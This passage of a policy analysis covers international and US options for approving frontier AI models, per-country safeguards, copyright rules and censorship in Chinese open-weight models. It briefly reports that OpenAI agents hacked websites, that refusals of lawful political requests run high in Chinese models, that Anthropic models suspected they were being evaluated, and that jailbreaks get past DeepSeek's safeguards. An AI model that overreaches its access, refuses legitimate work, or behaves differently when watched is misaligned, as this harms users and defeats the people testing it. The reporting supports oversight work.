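The gaps matter more today because most countries have no law on frontier models, and a model can cause harm in a country where nobody approved it. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* mentions OpenAI's admission that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. An Australian rule on which models may be sold there would not have stopped agents that OpenAI was running itself.

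When one state's decision led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, customers all over the world lost the model, and their own governments had no part in it. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

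### Mutual recognition of evaluations

Mutual recognition is the least ambitious design. Authorities first agree on a set of tests and on how competent and independent a tester must be. A developer then submits its model to one authority, usually the one in its home country, which tests the model and sends the results to the others. Each accepts the results in place of its own evaluation, then decides for itself whether to allow release. Regulators of medicines and aircraft already have agreements of this kind.

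Under this design, governments accept each other's tests and each keeps its veto. They could also accept each other's decisions, but few would agree to do so for a model they thought dangerous. A state that stays out can set its own procedure, though developers have to go through it separately and other authorities ignore the state's test results. Developers might then launch last in small countries that stay out.

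The main obstacle is that governments don't trust each other's tests. The US government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models its voluntary review covers, and European officials can hardly rely on a test they aren't allowed to read. They might also doubt the results of CAISI, the small American testing centre. China's pre-launch test gives priority to political content, so a British evaluator would learn little from it about cyberattacks.

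National testing institutes would be the natural partners in such an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the members of their international network as the UK, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China was not a member. In September 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe would work with Canada and other countries on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security. Each authority could cooperate on methods in this way and still ignore a foreign result.

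### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify states and leave companies and individual models to national regulators.

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator applies them to the developers under its authority.
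3. The organisation checks whether the state's law and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

The proposal borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. A reluctant government would have a reason to join, because its exporters would lose customers if it stayed out. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wants to use the same kind of pressure. He told the Barbados summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

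A coalition also has far more influence over developers than one market does. In the earlier example, the strict market brought in 20 out of a developer's 100. A developer that could not split its product would leave that market if applying the rule everywhere cost it more than 18 in other countries. If a coalition worth 60 adopted the same rule, that limit would rise to 58. The developer earns only 40 outside the coalition, so it would always lose more by leaving than by staying.

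The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used an unapproved model to help design a car part. A ban on the AI service itself would be easier to police, but it would put less pressure on a country that sells little AI abroad. Most frontier developers are also American, and it is hard to imagine Japan or Germany refusing American goods because the United States had no certificate.

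### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's main incentive is access to advanced chips. He starts with national regulation, in which developers first notify the government of a planned training run and later submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants must make similar cases. The next step would be his two approvals, one before training and one at release.

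The second institution is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would bring national rules closer together and check that states were enforcing them. Like the nuclear agency, it would also help its members benefit from the technology, through research and shared access. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of testing institutes, beginning with joint work on evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres.

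The agency's power over outsiders would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. To help exporters track the chips, Belfield suggests giving each one a unique identifier in a registry, then adding random audits and eventually security features built into the hardware. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late or missing response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run.

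The last institution he proposes is a US-led public-private partnership that would carry out frontier training for a group of allies. It would start with a pilot, absorb other projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. Governments would then have few separate developers to license, but they would depend heavily on the United States.

Chips suit this purpose because few companies make them. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He also expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the largest companies. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power.

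He acknowledges that his plans would be much less compelling if more computation stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms, or training across many sites, reduced the need for large data centres. The politics have also become harder since he wrote in September 2024. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The US government now changes its chip rules for China on its own, so Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that a certificate from an international agency would secure their supply of chips.

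### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg in September 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He would model it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said later that month that the proposed body would evaluate AI models before release to check that they were "aligned" with their intended purpose. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Solomon had discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts.

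The two descriptions don't quite match. A body that only recommends could publish a worrying test result, but it couldn't stop a launch. In November Carney set a lower minimum for international cooperation: developing monitoring methods and sharing lessons about responding to incidents. On 3 December Solomon said the board was urgently needed but did not directly say whether it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

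| Design | Who tests | Who decides on a model | A state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | One participating authority | Each government, for its own market | Others ignore its results; developers need a separate test there |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Left to each national system | National regulator | Members restrict its exports and possibly its chip supply |
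| International agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | Developers and independent evaluators | National regulator | It cannot import the most advanced chips |
| Technology Stability Board (Canada) | The board, according to Solomon | Apparently each government | Not yet specified |

Under all of these designs, governments rather than an international body would still decide whether to approve individual models. This makes the plans easier to accept, but two members could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

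### Where the talks stand

On 22 September, 20 countries including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey issued a joint statement at the United Nations. It asked governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that his officials had already decided to press G20 members not to create new oversight bodies before the leaders' summit in Miami in December.

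The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament, three advocacy groups urge EU leaders to back Canada's board.

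The election changes less than EU officials may hope. The president still conducts foreign policy, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 of 100 seats. Congress could more easily pass an American testing law, and other governments might recognise the test results.

Guterres wants states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it.

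The United States has been more willing to hold one-on-one talks with China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Before the next meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

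Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and that China opposed the chip rule Washington had issued three days earlier. Neither account describes an exchange of testing methods, which could still follow and would be a first step towards mutual recognition.

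### Federal and state law in the United States

American developers face a smaller version of the same problem, because several states have their own frontier laws. Congress can solve it through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, so that stricter state rules remain in force, or a ceiling, so that states may not go further. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would replace New York's 72-hour deadline and a floor would leave it in place.

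An earlier attempt at broad preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried executive action, including the December 2025 order against state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

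The main proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it preempted state laws so broadly that it was harmful overall.

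The sponsors, three from each party, narrowed that clause and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, supports the bill, according to Capitol Releases. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

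The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. "Development" would presumably include a training run. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and an order could be renewed only after a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, and the developer could challenge the order in court. These rules would give developers clearer protection than Anthropic had in June.

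In return, the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new", the summary lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI and their laws protecting children.

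Trahan changed her position on 19 November. Her latest outline proposes a federal minimum standard, so states could keep laws that protect people more. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan has not released the full text, and the outline does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

Technology companies have more to gain from a ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules than the national one. Under a floor, states could still do so, and a developer operating nationwide would probably follow the strictest state, much as carmakers followed California. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a debate on 1 December, the group's chief executive,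 Matt Schruers, gave an example of conflicting demands from online safety law, where some rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

The new Congress will take up the question in January. The Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a floor that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

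### Whether a common standard would be too weak

No majority of countries can impose a standard on the United States or China the way a majority in Congress can impose one on an unwilling U.S. state. An international standard therefore needs the consent of the governments that matter most, and they can refuse anything stricter than they already want. A weak standard could be worse than none if officials elsewhere treated compliance with it as proof that a model was safe.

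Supporters can answer by making the standard a minimum, as Trahan now proposes domestically. Stricter countries may still demand their own tests, though, which would bring back some of the duplication. A group of willing countries could also start without the others and use access to its markets or chips to draw them in. But a group without the United States would have little power over most frontier training runs and would depend on American goodwill for many of its chips.

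### Large firms and the choice of tester

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that the largest developers would write common rules to suit themselves. He was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had asked for looser American antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez said a few Silicon Valley firms should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". He has a commercial interest in this, but the history of the European Code shows that large developers do influence the rules they later follow.

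A single procedure gives lobbyists a single target, but a small country's regulator may be easier to overwhelm than a well-funded common body. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds limit the burden on smaller firms. However, each of the largest developers would choose and retain its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please its client. The bill is meant to limit this problem through licensing and an annual government report on verifiers' independence. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes giving evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public, for example by pairing the research organisation RAND with a civil rights group.

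### One mistake in every market

A common procedure also spreads its errors. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. If they share one procedure with the same error rate, there is a 10% chance that all ten approve it. If they decide separately, the chance of that is only one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one country approves the model is

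1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Separate decisions are safer if the harm stays in the country that made the mistake, as it might with poor medical advice. They are much more dangerous if one release can endanger everyone, as with open weights or a model that attacks computers abroad. In the second case, separate procedures would fail 65% of the time and the common procedure 10%. The real gap would be smaller, because regulators who see the same evidence from a developer tend to make the same mistakes.

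The calculation supports a common procedure for the most serious risks. But under a common procedure, wrongly refusing a harmless model would keep a useful product from everyone. Mutual recognition reduces that problem by letting each government make its own decision from the shared results.

### What governments learn from differing rules

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, makes the fullest case for letting governments keep different rules. He draws on "experimentalist governance", a theory in which independent governments share broad goals but don't know which policies will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what succeeds. Their rules may converge over time, but nobody has to choose the right one at the start. Crum thinks this suits AI because its risks are so uncertain, and he reads the EU's AI Act as one open-ended experiment among several.

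American states make the same argument. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called them "laboratories of democracy" at the December debate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia also opposed a three-year ban on state rules because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". International agreements usually take even longer to change. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer and others, similarly argues that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy.

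Governments learn less from having different rules if developers apply one framework everywhere. OpenAI uses a combined document for California and the EU, which makes it hard to tell whether either law improved its behaviour, and if so, which one. To compare results, governments would also need to define incidents and run tests in similar ways, which they are unlikely to do without some agreement.

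Trial and error also works poorly when the harm is irreversible. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Crum's theory allows for considerable cooperation, since governments can learn from one another only if they share results. It supports common tests and incident reports much more than a common decision on release. Tests and incident reports are also the area in which the United States and China have shown some willingness to talk.

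## Whether one model can satisfy each regulator separately

The four views disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how easily a developer can sell different versions of a model. If this is easy, the developer can limit a strict regulator's requirements to that regulator's market. Otherwise, it must apply them everywhere or leave that market. A developer can change some parts of a frontier model by country within days, but others only by retraining it. A frontier model is therefore only partly indivisible, whereas Bradford treats indivisibility as a condition that a product either meets or fails.

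### What a developer can change after training

A customer's request to a hosted model passes through several layers of software around the weights. The developer's system checks the account and its recent number of requests. A classifier, usually a smaller model, screens the request for forbidden subjects. The main model then processes the request with the developer's standing instructions and may use tools such as web search or code execution. Another classifier can screen the answer before the customer sees it.

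The developer can set each of these layers by country. It could block detailed questions about viruses in one market, switch off code execution in another and ask for proof of identity in a third. The release date is even easier to vary.

Rules about where customers are located are easier to follow than rules about who they are. A payment card and a network address are reasonably good evidence of a customer's location but don't prove nationality, which is why Anthropic had to shut off access for everyone in June.

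Developers fine-tune models to decline certain requests, so some refusal behaviour is stored in the weights. A developer could fine-tune a separate version for one country without repeating the expensive pre-training, but would then have two versions to test and maintain. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes outside groups that used roughly this method to change the political behaviour of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

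Newer models also gain ability from the computation they use while answering (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A developer could cap that computation in one market and sell a weaker service there from the same weights.

### What the training run fixes

A single model has the same training data in every market. If a regulator decides that the developer should have left certain books out, a filter can stop the model from quoting them to local users, but the weights still reflect them. Because the training data are shared, X's agreement to stop training Grok on Europeans' public posts changed the model for users everywhere.

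The amount of computation is also fixed. If the training run took 10^26 operations, the developer can't tell EU regulators that the European version took fewer than 10^25. It could offer Europe a smaller model trained on the large one's answers, but the AI Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, so some of the large model's computation would count towards the smaller one's total.

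Security during training protects the weights that every market will use. If someone steals them halfway through the run, the thief has the model no matter which country's security rules the developer was following.

Tests before or during the training run produce one set of results for all markets. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, so they can do some tests late. But they can't go back and pause the run at the moment a dangerous ability first appeared.

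### The price of a second model

A rough estimate shows how much more a second model costs than a filter. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example needed about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computation costs

70 million × $2 = $140 million,

before salaries, data and failed attempts. For the filter, suppose that 20 engineers on $500,000 a year spend six months building it, which costs $5 million. Suppose also that it adds 2% to a bill of $500 million a year for answering that country's requests, which is another $10 million. On these assumptions, the second model costs about nine times as much as the filter in its first year. A run ten times larger would cost ten times as much, while the filter's price would hardly change.

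Filters seem cheap to run, though little about their cost is public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same price for both models, although Fable has more safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic's current filtering system, introduced earlier in 2026, made filtering much cheaper.

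The comparison may be different for a developer that trains cheaply. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's developers claimed to have built their model for less than $6 million. At that price, a second model would cost less than the filter in this example. But the figure is the company's own, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly training on OpenAI's data, which, if true, would mean that OpenAI had already paid for part of the work.

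Even a separate model costing $140 million would not necessarily deter a large developer, since that is 7% of a year's revenue for one that earns $2 billion a year in the strict market. Time and chips are bigger obstacles. If the developer trained the second model after the first, customers in that market would wait more than three months longer. If it trained both at once, it would need another 29,000 chips, which it could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model. Almada and Radu are right that general-purpose models are hard to divide, but a developer could do it with enough money, time and chips, and would if a rule reduced the model's value elsewhere enough.

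### Copyright duties for training done elsewhere

EU copyright law allows companies to copy text and data for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with that law and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106 of the Act says that any provider selling such a model in the EU should meet this obligation, wherever the copying for training took place.

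Suppose a novelist in Lyon opts out and an American developer copies her book onto a server in Texas. If the recital is right, the developer must leave the book out of training if it wants to sell the model in Europe. Since the developer trains only one model, Brazilians also get a model trained without the book.

The law firm Freshfields reads the provision as an attempt to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training. Without it, a developer could train a model in the country with the weakest copyright law, sell it in Europe and gain an advantage over competitors that trained theirs there.

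The main objection is that copyright law is territorial. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) points out that a country's copyright law mainly governs activities, such as training, that occur in that country. American law would therefore decide whether the copying in Texas was lawful. On this view, the developer has not broken EU copyright law, so a policy to comply with that law need not cover the Texas copy.

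*All AIs on the EU* (2025) raises a second problem. The claim about training abroad appears in the recital but not in Article 53, which contains the duty. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't bind anyone the way articles do.

The Commission's best answer is that the Act regulates the sale of models within EU territory and only makes a copyright policy a condition of that sale. Article 53 could mean that a provider must follow EU copyright law where that law applies, or that it must follow the law's standards in all its training. A court may use a recital to choose between two possible meanings. The recital leaves little doubt about what the legislators wanted, but it is less clear that they enacted it.

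Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's language about training abroad refers to the copyright policy, not to the separate duty to publish a summary of the training content. This limit has little practical effect, because a summary published for Europe describes the same data that went into the model sold everywhere else.

How much the rule would burden a developer depends on how much data rightsholders withhold by opting out. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. If rightsholders withheld a tenth of that, the developer would have to pay for licences, do without 1.5 trillion tokens in every market or train a second model. If they withheld only a few thousand novels, the developer would probably leave them out, because losing them would make almost no difference to the model.

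### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both released on 1 September, as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards designed to allow such work, and Anthropic offers it only through trusted-access programmes, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

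Anthropic sold the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way. When someone asked Fable 5 about a restricted subject, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes these controls as a layer, separate from the weights, that Anthropic applies when the model runs.

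The filter makes the product somewhat worse. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In June, a journalist at Understanding AI found that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed that. If a developer applied such a filter in only one country, only customers there would be affected by these mistakes.

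A developer could use the same method to satisfy two governments. Customers in a country that wants cyber refusals would get Fable, while vetted organisations elsewhere could get Mythos. Anthropic already restricts some access by country. It currently limits Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak.

Separate filters work well for a government that cares about what its own residents receive, but they do little for one that fears attacks from abroad. If Germany requires the stricter version and another country allows the looser one, a criminal in the second country can still use the looser version against a German hospital. Filters also don't help a government that thinks the weights themselves are too dangerous to exist, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

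A regulator also has to check which version its residents get. Anthropic planned to give Fable 5 users worse answers, without telling them, when they appeared to be working on rival frontier models. It dropped the secrecy after a backlash and now tells users when it switches them to Opus 4.8. A test in one country would not necessarily have revealed what users in another were getting. The fallback model also needs testing. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback.

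### Chinese content rules in open weights

China's rules for chatbots apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore put its political restrictions in a filter on its Chinese service and publish weights without them. But research suggests that developers have put at least some of these restrictions into the weights, so the restrictions also affect foreign users.

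Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested whether R1 censors political subjects when people run it on their own computers. They identified 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. About 90% of the questions they gathered on these topics came from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored.

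The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, which left 10,030. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step on these questions. It gave a standard answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. Because of how the questions were selected, the study does not show how often R1 censors, but it does show that the restrictions remain when no Chinese company is running the model.

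*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models refuse. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, the United States and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the United States and 28.5% of those about invented places.

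| Models | China | United States | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the gap between China and the United States, since the requests were identical except for the country. The 24.0% figure matters more for most foreign users, because it suggests that Chinese models are also less willing to help with politics elsewhere. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the models' weights or the companies' filters produced the refusals.

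Some restrictions do come from filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitive questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max produced server errors, a sign that something had blocked them before they reached the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that refusal rates mean little unless researchers say whose service they used to reach the model. It also shows that the problem rarely arises in ordinary business, with Chinese models persistently refusing just 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping.

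A model's political answers can also depend on the language of the question. The American testing centre CAISI examined the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points on the test questions, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The low English figure is not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' results, because CAISI measured agreement with official claims, while Liu and colleagues measured refusals to help with political activity.

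It is hard to prove that Chinese law caused all this, because training data from a censored internet would have some of the same effects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions in Chinese. A version of ChatGLM released before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023 refused 10% of them. Three Chinese models released afterwards refused between about 32% and 60%. The timing suggests that the law was a cause, but a single early model is weak evidence.

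Siegmann and Anderljung thought that exports by Chinese firms, which include open-weight models, might carry some Chinese rules into other markets. A Canadian who downloads a censored Chinese model gets some of the restrictions, even though Beijing has not required anyone in Canada to use such a model. This happens because the developer found it easier to publish the version it had already built.

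Foreign users can remove much of this censorship. Naseh and colleagues got around R1's censorship in about 98% of cases. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported that the American company CTGT had distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash by training it on that model's answers. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions and found that the new one had not inherited the censorship. CTGT sells distilled models, although none based on Chinese models, and it tested only one pair of models. Earlier research had found that censorship carried over into models distilled from R1, so the result may depend on how the new model is trained.

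Albergotti concludes that people can strip out other guardrails just as easily. A government that makes a developer train its open model to refuse help with cyberattacks can't expect the refusals to last once the weights are public. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek had already suggested this. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

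### What a refusal to allow training can achieve

Governments can make different decisions about release without conflict, since a model can be on sale in Japan and banned in France. Different decisions about training do conflict, because a training run either happens or it doesn't. The effect of a refusal depends on the refusing government's connection to the run.

| Government that refuses | Its means | What the developer can still do |
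|---|---|---|
| Host of the data centre | Orders to the site, seizure of equipment | Move the run to another country |
| Home government | Orders to the company and its staff | Very little, unless the parent company moves |
| Supplier of the chips | Export licences | Use chips it already has, or buy elsewhere |
| Country whose citizens work on the model | Legal duties on those people | Replace them |
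| Large market | A ban on selling the finished model | Train anyway and give up that market |

The host government can stop the training run most directly, but it only controls that site. A developer that has saved a checkpoint can copy the weights to a data centre abroad and continue there, if it can find enough chips and no export rule prevents the transfer. If the host refuses, the developer is therefore delayed by perhaps a few months when capacity is available elsewhere, and by much longer when it isn't.

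A foreign country's control over its market gives it much less power to stop a training run than to influence how the developer carries it out. Suppose a planned model would earn 100, of which 20 would come from a country that refuses to allow the training. The developer would lose all 100 by cancelling the run but only 20 if it went ahead and the country banned the model, so it goes ahead. Now suppose the country will allow sales if the developer carries out extra safety tests during training, at a cost of 1. The developer will do the tests to keep the 20, and customers in every other market will also get the tested model.

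To influence training, the country has to announce such a condition before the developer chooses its data and reserves its chips, perhaps a year before there is a model to sell. A developer that learns of the condition after the training run can't comply without training again, which on the earlier estimate costs $140 million instead of the price of some tests. It might give up that country's market instead.

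Two countries can also make demands that no single training run can meet, for instance if one requires data that the other forbids. A filter can't solve this, so the developer would have to train twice or choose between the markets.

By Caputo's argument, control over training may weaken with time. Governments can track who is carrying out large pre-training runs because these need so many chips and so much power. In January 2025 he cited reports that such runs were bringing smaller gains, though he noted that experts disagreed. If more of a model's ability comes from later training and from computation when it answers, more companies can reach the frontier and a government has fewer large projects to watch. Developers could also repeat those later stages for particular countries at lower cost. A host government could still forbid a large pre-training run, but the developer might take weights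 it already had and add the abilities that worried the government somewhere else.

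## How several approvals combine when they add up and when they contradict

Governments' requirements are cumulative when a developer can meet all of them, however much work that takes, and contradictory when meeting one means breaking another. California and the EU both require a safety framework, and OpenAI satisfies both with largely the same text. But a developer cannot obey both orders if one government tells it to keep foreigners away from a model and another tells it to give European officials access to it.

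The strictest regulator can decide for everyone only if the requirements are cumulative. Even then, it decides only what the developer must do to the model, and the launch date may depend on a different authority.

### Three reviews of one model

If a developer wants to launch everywhere on the same day, the slowest authority sets the date, even if they all approve. If the reviews take one, two and six months, the launch has to wait six months. The slowest authority may just be short of staff. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire the previous autumn, when some leadership posts were empty. If the EU required approval before launch, its hiring problems could also delay the launch in other countries, such as Brazil.

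Reviews also vary in length, so the expected wait for the last one is longer than the average review. Suppose three authorities work independently, each takes three months on average, and review times follow an exponential distribution. Many reviews then end quickly while a few take much longer, and however long a review has already lasted, the expected remaining wait is still three months.

If the authorities work one after another, the developer waits 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 months on average. If they all start at once, the first answer comes after 3 ÷ 3 = 1 month on average, because any of the three may finish first. The second takes another 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 months and the last another 3, so the total is

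1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 months.

If each review took exactly three months, the developer would have all its answers in three months. The other 2.5 months come from unpredictable review times, so a deadline helps a good deal. If every authority had to answer within three months, the average wait for all three would fall to about 2.7 months. However, an official who runs out of time may refuse to be safe. The American AI Security Act, the bill introduced in November, avoids this by letting the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline.

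If a developer needs approval from three authorities, and each approves with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the probability of getting all three approvals is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the authorities always agree, the probability is 0.9. Real regulators would fall somewhere in between, since they see much of the same evidence.

Three approvals may be worth less than they seem, because a model that behaves better in tests than it does with customers could mislead all three authorities in the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic thinks this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

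### What a delay costs

These waits are long compared with the time a model stays ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

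In the example, a single review finishes within seven weeks 42% of the time, but all three parallel reviews finish within that time only 7% of the time. A typical leading model would be out of date before it went on sale worldwide if its rivals launched on time. If the rivals had to pass the same reviews, they would be delayed too, and the order in which developers launched might hardly change. Customers would still wait longer for better models, but a developer would lose business mainly to competitors that escape review.

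Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, postponed pre-training of the company's next model by six weeks, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he called the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The average single review in the example takes twice as long as that delay.

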